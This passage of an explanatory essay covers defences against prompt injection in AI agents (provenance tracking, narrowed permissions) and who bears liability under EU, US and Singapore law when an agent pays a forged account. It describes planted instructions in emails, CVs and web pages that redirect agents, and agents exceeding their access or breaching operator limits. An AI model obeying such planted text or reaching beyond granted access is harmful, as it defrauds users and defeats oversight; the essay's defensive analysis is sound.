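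These results are good, but they are weak evidence that tracking provenance produced them. When Yan and colleagues removed the source tags and retrained the network to spot malicious add-ons, F1 fell by only 0.49 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit on that task came from how the network selected and compared passages. On AgentDojo, the outside content reached the controller as part of each recorded run, not as separate external material.

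The comparison also somewhat favours PROVISO, because Yan and colleagues trained it separately on labelled examples from each benchmark but ran the other defences as released. They did not test attacks designed to beat it. To choose between two runs, the software must first try both in a copy of the environment, which is easy with a simulated bank but much harder with a real one.

The base-rate problem also remains. Nearly half of the 707 calls in the test of unsafe tool calls were unsafe. PROVISO missed one of those 340 calls and wrongly blocked five of the 367 safe ones, or 1.4%. If 100 of 100,000 calls were injected, those rates would produce about 1,460 alarms, of which 7% would be real. That is better than 4.5%, but a reviewer would hardly notice the difference. Five wrongly blocked calls are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

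Yan and colleagues recommend using PROVISO alongside permission controls and human confirmation of irreversible actions.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Some security specialists would start with permission controls. If an agent can do little damage, it matters less whether anyone can distinguish malicious inputs from legitimate ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that security should not depend on detection alone while research on prompt injection is immature. It recommends fixed limits outside the model that no text in the context can override.

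The Forum draws on the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is especially dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposal is to forbid any agent from having all three. The firm's agent has all three, since it sees the accounts, reads supplier emails and can send messages. The firm could break the combination by letting the agent send messages only to approved addresses.

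The firm could replace the payment tool that accepts an account number with one that accepts a supplier's name and looks up the account in the directory. The agent then could not pay 9082, whatever the email or the old note contained. This needs no detector and produces no alarms to review. It works equally well whether an attacker deceived the agent or the agent copied the wrong number, which investigators often cannot tell apart even afterwards.

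This is a strong argument, and for the choice of account it seems to me hard to beat.

But many choices cannot be fixed in advance. One reader of NIST's August post pointed out in a comment that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. With the narrower tool, a forger could still inflate the amount on the invoice, and a payment limit would only cap the loss. The amount has to come from outside the firm, so the software still has to track which document supplied it and check whether it matches the order.

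The forger can also target the directory. Somebody will have to update it when Marlow changes banks one day. If the agent is allowed to do that based on an email, the forger only needs to get 9082 into the directory, and the new payment tool will then send the money to 9082.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that narrow permissions also make agents less useful, particularly for recurring work that needs the same access every day. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues raised the related problem of how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. NIST's August post warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

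The two approaches overlap. The Forum lists CaMeL among its fixed controls, although CaMeL works by tracking where data came from. A rule that bank details come only from the directory limits the agent's powers and is also a rule about provenance. The firm can build that rule into the payment tool, use source labels for values that must come from outside, such as the amount, and use detectors to decide when to narrow permissions. Changes to the directory should go to a person, because they are rare enough for someone to phone Marlow each time, on a number that did not come from the email.

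## Who answers when the cause stays uncertain?

When software fails to stop a bad payment, somebody has to bear the loss, often before anyone knows why the agent made the payment. Some laws require companies to keep records and report incidents, and others determine who pays when the records don't establish the cause. The European Union has detailed rules of both kinds, but it has postponed most of the record-keeping rules, which probably wouldn't cover the agent that paid the Marlow invoice anyway.

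### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems. The law firm Cooley lists the main areas as employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not among them. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. In the Marlow case, the agent's developer would be the provider and the firm the deployer.

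The duty to keep logs was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

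Once the duty applies, the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Deployers have the same minimum. This would be too short for the Marlow case. The note was eight months old at the time of the payment, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of how the agent came to write it.

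### Whether a log must identify the source

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo an unplanned substantial change, or to monitoring the system once it is in use. These general requirements do not mention where an input came from or which input led to an action.

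Suppose a recruitment agent ranks 40 job applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to put that applicant first. A log might record only the time, the model version and the final ranking. An investigator would need a fuller log, which also includes the text of every CV and its sender, to find the instruction.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 12 as covering the identification of inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader duty still. It contends that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet the requirement where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight.

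The wording favours a narrower reading. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12 requires the log to include at least the period of use, the database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It explicitly requires a record of input data for no other kind of system. A court could still decide that a recruitment agent's provider can't identify risky situations without recording the CVs. Even then, the provider would have to log the inputs, not establish which one affected the decision. A log could satisfy Article 12 and still fail the conditions for auditability that Nian and colleagues set out.

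### Reporting an incident before explaining it

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A misdirected payment of £4,200 would probably not qualify. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a deployer can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

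The causal link in this rule is between the AI system and the harm, so a provider must report even if it does not know which input led the agent to act. Its first report may be incomplete. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This helps preserve the starting point for a counterfactual test.

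The reporting duty in Article 73 is outside the chapter whose dates moved, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are inside it, so the duty will have little practical effect before December 2027. Latham & Watkins notes that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

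The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) governs compensation for harm caused by defective products. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for harm from a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

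The firm could not use the Directive to recover its £4,200. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone doesn't count, so even a private individual whose agent paid the thief would probably get nothing under the Directive.

It could help someone who lost personal files. Suppose a woman asks an agent to organise her photographs. The agent reads a web page about organising files and then deletes ten years of family pictures. She sues the developer but doesn't know whether the page contained a planted instruction or the agent simply made a mistake. The Directive provides for several situations:

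| Situation | What the court does |
|---|---|
| She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible | Requires the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate |
| The developer fails to disclose that evidence | Presumes that the agent was defective |
| She proves that the agent was defective, and her loss is typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the loss |
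| Even after disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but she shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Presumes whichever of these she has shown to be likely but cannot prove |

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The last one lowers the standard of proof, but the claimant still has to show that her account is likely. She can show that proof would be difficult without explaining the model's inner workings.

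Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act contributes to the damage along with the defect. If a reasonably safe agent would have ignored the planted instruction, the developer therefore owes full compensation even though an attacker wrote it. Deciding what counts as reasonably safe is harder, because no agent resists every injection. The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult because prompt injection was named in 2022.

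The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the developer has at its disposal, so a developer that never recorded the agent's context has nothing to hand over and hasn't clearly failed to disclose anything. The woman could then rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. She could also argue that the missing logs broke a mandatory safety rule, which is a separate ground for presuming a defect. But the AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply yet, and it would never apply to an ordinary photo organiser.

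### Three possible defendants for the invoice

If account 9082 belongs to a thief, the firm normally still owes Marlow £4,200, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt. Marlow doesn't have to prove why the agent chose that account. Between the two, the loss falls on the firm, which used the agent.

The firm can then try to recover the money from someone else. If the email was forged, the obvious defendant is the forger, who would be liable for fraud. But the firm may never find the forger, or may find that the money is gone. If Marlow wrote the email and 9082 is its account, nobody has lost anything.

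The agent's developer is easier to find. The firm would have to base its claim on their contract, which may well limit what the developer owes, or on the national law of negligence. It would also have to show that the developer had done something wrong. Suppose the firm reruns the decision and finds that the agent pays account 9082 only when the old note is in its context. The developer could reply that the firm let its agent store notes without checking them and gave it a tool that accepts any account number. The rerun supports that argument, but it also supports the firm's possible answer that a competent agent should have noticed that the note conflicted with the directory.

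The Product Liability Directive does not make a business liable merely for using a defective product, so it would rarely help a third party suing the firm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with rules on disclosure and causation for fault-based claims, including claims against deployers, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Such claims therefore depend on the law of each member state.

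### Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable, add technical controls, and give users enough information to use the agent responsibly. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. The framework creates no new right to compensation and no presumption about causes. In the case of the Marlow payment, it would help most if it led the firm and the developer to agree beforehand who was responsible for checking bank details.

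The United States leaves most of these questions to state law on contracts, negligence and defective products. A California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the harm or that somebody else was also at fault, and the law does not make the cause any easier to investigate.

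American courts have already dealt with this kind of invoice fraud, though without an AI agent. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters broke into the email accounts of both a buyer and a seller of trucks. The buyer received new bank details that conflicted with earlier ones and sent about $570,000 to the fraudsters. A federal court in Florida left the loss with the buyer, because the buyer was better placed to discover the fraud and could have confirmed the details by phone. The firm's case looks similar, since its own directory listed a different account. A court taking this approach wouldn't need to know whether the email or the note determined the agent's choice.

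### Should responsibility follow the cause?

Many people would start from the principle that whoever caused the harm should pay for it. The developer should pay if its model failed to act on a plain warning, and the firm should pay if its staff disabled a check. This gives each party a reason to fix the part it controls. It also protects a small business that chose a reputable agent, set sensible limits and was still unlucky.

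But this depends on somebody tracing the cause. The incidents from 2025 and 2026 often had several causes, and the company with the best evidence was usually one of the parties that might be at fault. A victim who must prove the cause with someone else's records may lose a valid claim.

The alternative is to hold the deployer responsible whatever the cause. The deployer decided what the agent would do and how much access it had, it benefits from the work, and it can buy insurance. Employers are liable for many of their employees' mistakes for much the same reasons. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it rejected the airline's suggestion that a chatbot on its website was responsible for its own false statements. Under this rule, a victim has to show only that the firm's agent caused the damage. The firm also has a strong reason to adopt simple protections,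 such as a payment tool that looks up accounts in the directory.

A deployer can't retrain a model and may have no way to detect a flaw that affects thousands of the developer's customers. If deployers absorb every unexplained loss, developers pay too little for the unreliability of their products. A small deployer may also be unable to pay, in which case holding it liable does little for the victim.

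The two positions can be combined by having the deployer compensate the victim first and then recover what it can from the developer or the attacker. The cause would still affect who ultimately bears the loss, but the victim wouldn't have to wait for it to be established or pay for the investigation. This seems better for outsiders such as Marlow, who had no say in how the agent worked. The case for assigning liability by cause is stronger between the deployer and the developer, because they could have negotiated their responsibilities in advance.

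### Reasons to keep or lose the logs

The choice of rule also affects whether anyone keeps records. Suppose that the firm's agent, instead of misdirecting a payment, sends Marlow's confidential prices to a rival, and Marlow claims £10,000. With full logs, Marlow has a 60% chance of proving the firm at fault. Without them, its chance is 20%, or 90% if the court presumes fault whenever logs are missing. If the firm has to pay regardless, the logs give it a 25% chance of recovering the full amount from the developer. All these percentages are invented, but they show how the incentives work:

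| Rule | Firm's expected cost with logs | Without logs | Effect of keeping logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow must prove fault | £6,000 | £2,000 | Costs the firm £4,000 |
| Marlow must prove fault, but the court presumes it if logs are missing | £6,000 | £9,000 | Saves the firm £3,000 |
| The firm pays whatever the cause | £7,500 | £10,000 | Saves the firm £2,500 |

A rule based on fault therefore rewards a company for keeping poor records unless missing records count against it. Holding the deployer responsible gives it a reason to keep logs, because it needs them to recover money from others. The developer has less reason to preserve its records. It may hold the only copy of the model that made the decision, and it will be safest if nobody can test that model. The deployer could require the developer's cooperation in their contract, if it has enough bargaining power.

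A presumption also has to cover records that a company deleted on schedule or never made. US federal procedure is lenient here. Under Rule 37(e), courts can penalise a party for losing electronic evidence that it should have preserved for litigation. But they can tell a jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A firm that deleted its logs every month, before it had any reason to expect a dispute, would usually face no penalty.

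### What victims can find out

People outside the company can't seek any of this evidence until they learn about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If logs were kept for six months, a delay that long would leave a victim about half that time to ask for them. Europe's 15-day reporting limit might not have solved the problem, because it starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and the report goes to a regulator rather than the victim.

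The main US guidance on such incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Unlike NIST's concept paper on agent identity, it covers what to do after an agent misbehaves. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and coordinating with affected parties. The guidance also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors.

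Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is fair with regard to evidence, because all ten practices are voluntary and give victims no right to see a log or have a decision rerun. However, the guidance does encourage companies to keep evidence that a court could later order them to disclose.

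A footnote to the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits, and gives unauthorised financial transactions as a possible example. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker directed them, so they can't be the primary cause of a control incident. The payment to 9082 might therefore qualify if the agent ignored the directory on its own, but not if it followed instructions in a forger's email. The operator has to classify the event using its own evidence, perhaps before anyone can tell which explanation is right. An operator that would rather not admit to losing control of its agent has a reason to prefer the injection explanation, because it could then blame an attacker, though it would still have a cybersecurity incident to deal with.

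Often there is nothing to disclose because no one kept the records. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that customers lacked logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. It warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." The warning is correct, although AWS has a commercial interest in making it because it sells services that collect such data.

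Regulators can sometimes stop more evidence from disappearing. The July amendments on EUR-Lex let the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to their systems and to keep all the data and documents it needs to check compliance. This power covers, among others, agents whose developer also made the underlying model. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to prevent it from giving the evidence to a victim for a compensation claim.

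### Full prompts and other people's privacy

The most useful evidence also exposes the most private information. If the firm's agent had been processing the inbox all day, the context needed to rerun the Marlow decision could include job applications, medical certificates and private messages from people with no connection to the payment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep such data. The AI Act leaves those limits in place, and its requirement to keep logs for at least six months does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

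Keeping records as evidence can conflict sharply with users' privacy. In May 2025 a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement might need it as evidence. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and most of the people whose conversations OpenAI kept had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new material ended that September.

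The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data necessary to bring or defend legal claims, so a company does not have to destroy evidence it needs. But the exception is a weak basis for keeping every prompt indefinitely in case someone sues. The GDPR's right of access may also let a victim obtain their own personal data from a company's logs, though not the rest of the context.

The firm could vary how long it keeps records according to what the agent did. After a mailbox search, it might delete the context within weeks. After a payment to a new account, it might encrypt the full context, restrict access to investigators, and keep it until the time limit for a claim has passed. If a supplier complained, the firm would suspend deletion for every run that might be relevant.

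Stored notes need a different retention schedule. The firm should keep the email behind the Marlow note for as long as the agent can read the note, because a later payment could depend on it. This may mean keeping personal data for years. Alternatively, the firm can delete old notes when it deletes their sources. That would protect the supplier's privacy, and it would have removed the outdated advice before the agent paid the invoice.
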